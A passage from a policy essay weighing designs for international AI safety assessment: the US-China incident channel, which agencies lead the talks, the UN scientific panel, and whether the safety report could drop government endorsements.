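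Both countries described the September agreement as a way to manage risk. China said in its statement that the two could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *'Always under human control'*, 2026), and both governments confirmed the incident channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He warned against "illusions" about their differences (Reuters, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

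The talks include the two countries that an assessment most needs and cover many of the same risks, but they still lack shared evidence. Berkowitz noted that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Independent scientists could help by proposing definitions and grades of severity, which the two governments could adopt without endorsing a report or acknowledging the source.

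The choice of agency also matters. Treasury Secretary Bessent led the American preparations for the September dialogue (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). The National Security Council and the State Department had led the American side in an earlier round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In Geopolitechs' view, China treated those talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like past climate talks, while the Americans saw them as a specialised channel for AI risk.

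The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' agreement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and make sure someone acts on the results. An assessment needs such agencies too, because an adviser from a testing centre can comment from experience of examining the models, whereas a diplomat can mostly comment on the politics.

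However, this arrangement works only while political leaders don't object to it or don't know about it. If officials below the political level at a technical agency signed a report that the White House disliked, the White House could order them to stop.

Bilateral talks would not satisfy other countries either. The developing countries that fought for a voice in the UN panel would have none in talks between the United States and China. China would also lose something, since it has built much of its case on speaking up for those countries.

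### Asking for no endorsement

An assessment can also do without government endorsements. The ozone scientists never asked for them, so no government could make news by refusing. The safety report is already close to this. If the next edition listed individual reviewers and their employers instead of countries, an American official could comment on the draft again without the administration having to decide whether to back it.

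This is the easiest of the designs for the United States to accept, and it would probably do the report little harm in Washington, where the missing name already has no influence. It would do more harm elsewhere. A ministry in a small country can now tell its parliament that its own expert helped review the report, and governments would have less reason to release a good specialist if nobody credited them for it. China might object as well, since a list of individuals would include many Western scientists and hide the Chinese government's support for the work.

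Unendorsed reports can still influence governments. Pouget and colleagues cite the Stern Review, a 2006 British study of the economics of climate change, which the UN drew on without any formal arrangement. But Britain's Treasury could itself act on that report, and the ozone assessments informed regular decisions under a treaty. There is no comparable decision for the findings on AI to inform.

Dropping endorsement would not resolve the American objection to the UN panel, because the United States voted against the panel itself. It can do so again when the General Assembly reviews the panel's terms in 2027, and the other members can again outvote it. Where they don't need American consent, those members could also invite American scientists directly and use the network of institutes for technical evidence. The panel would then have American expertise and the support of many governments,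 but no assurance that the US government would read its findings.
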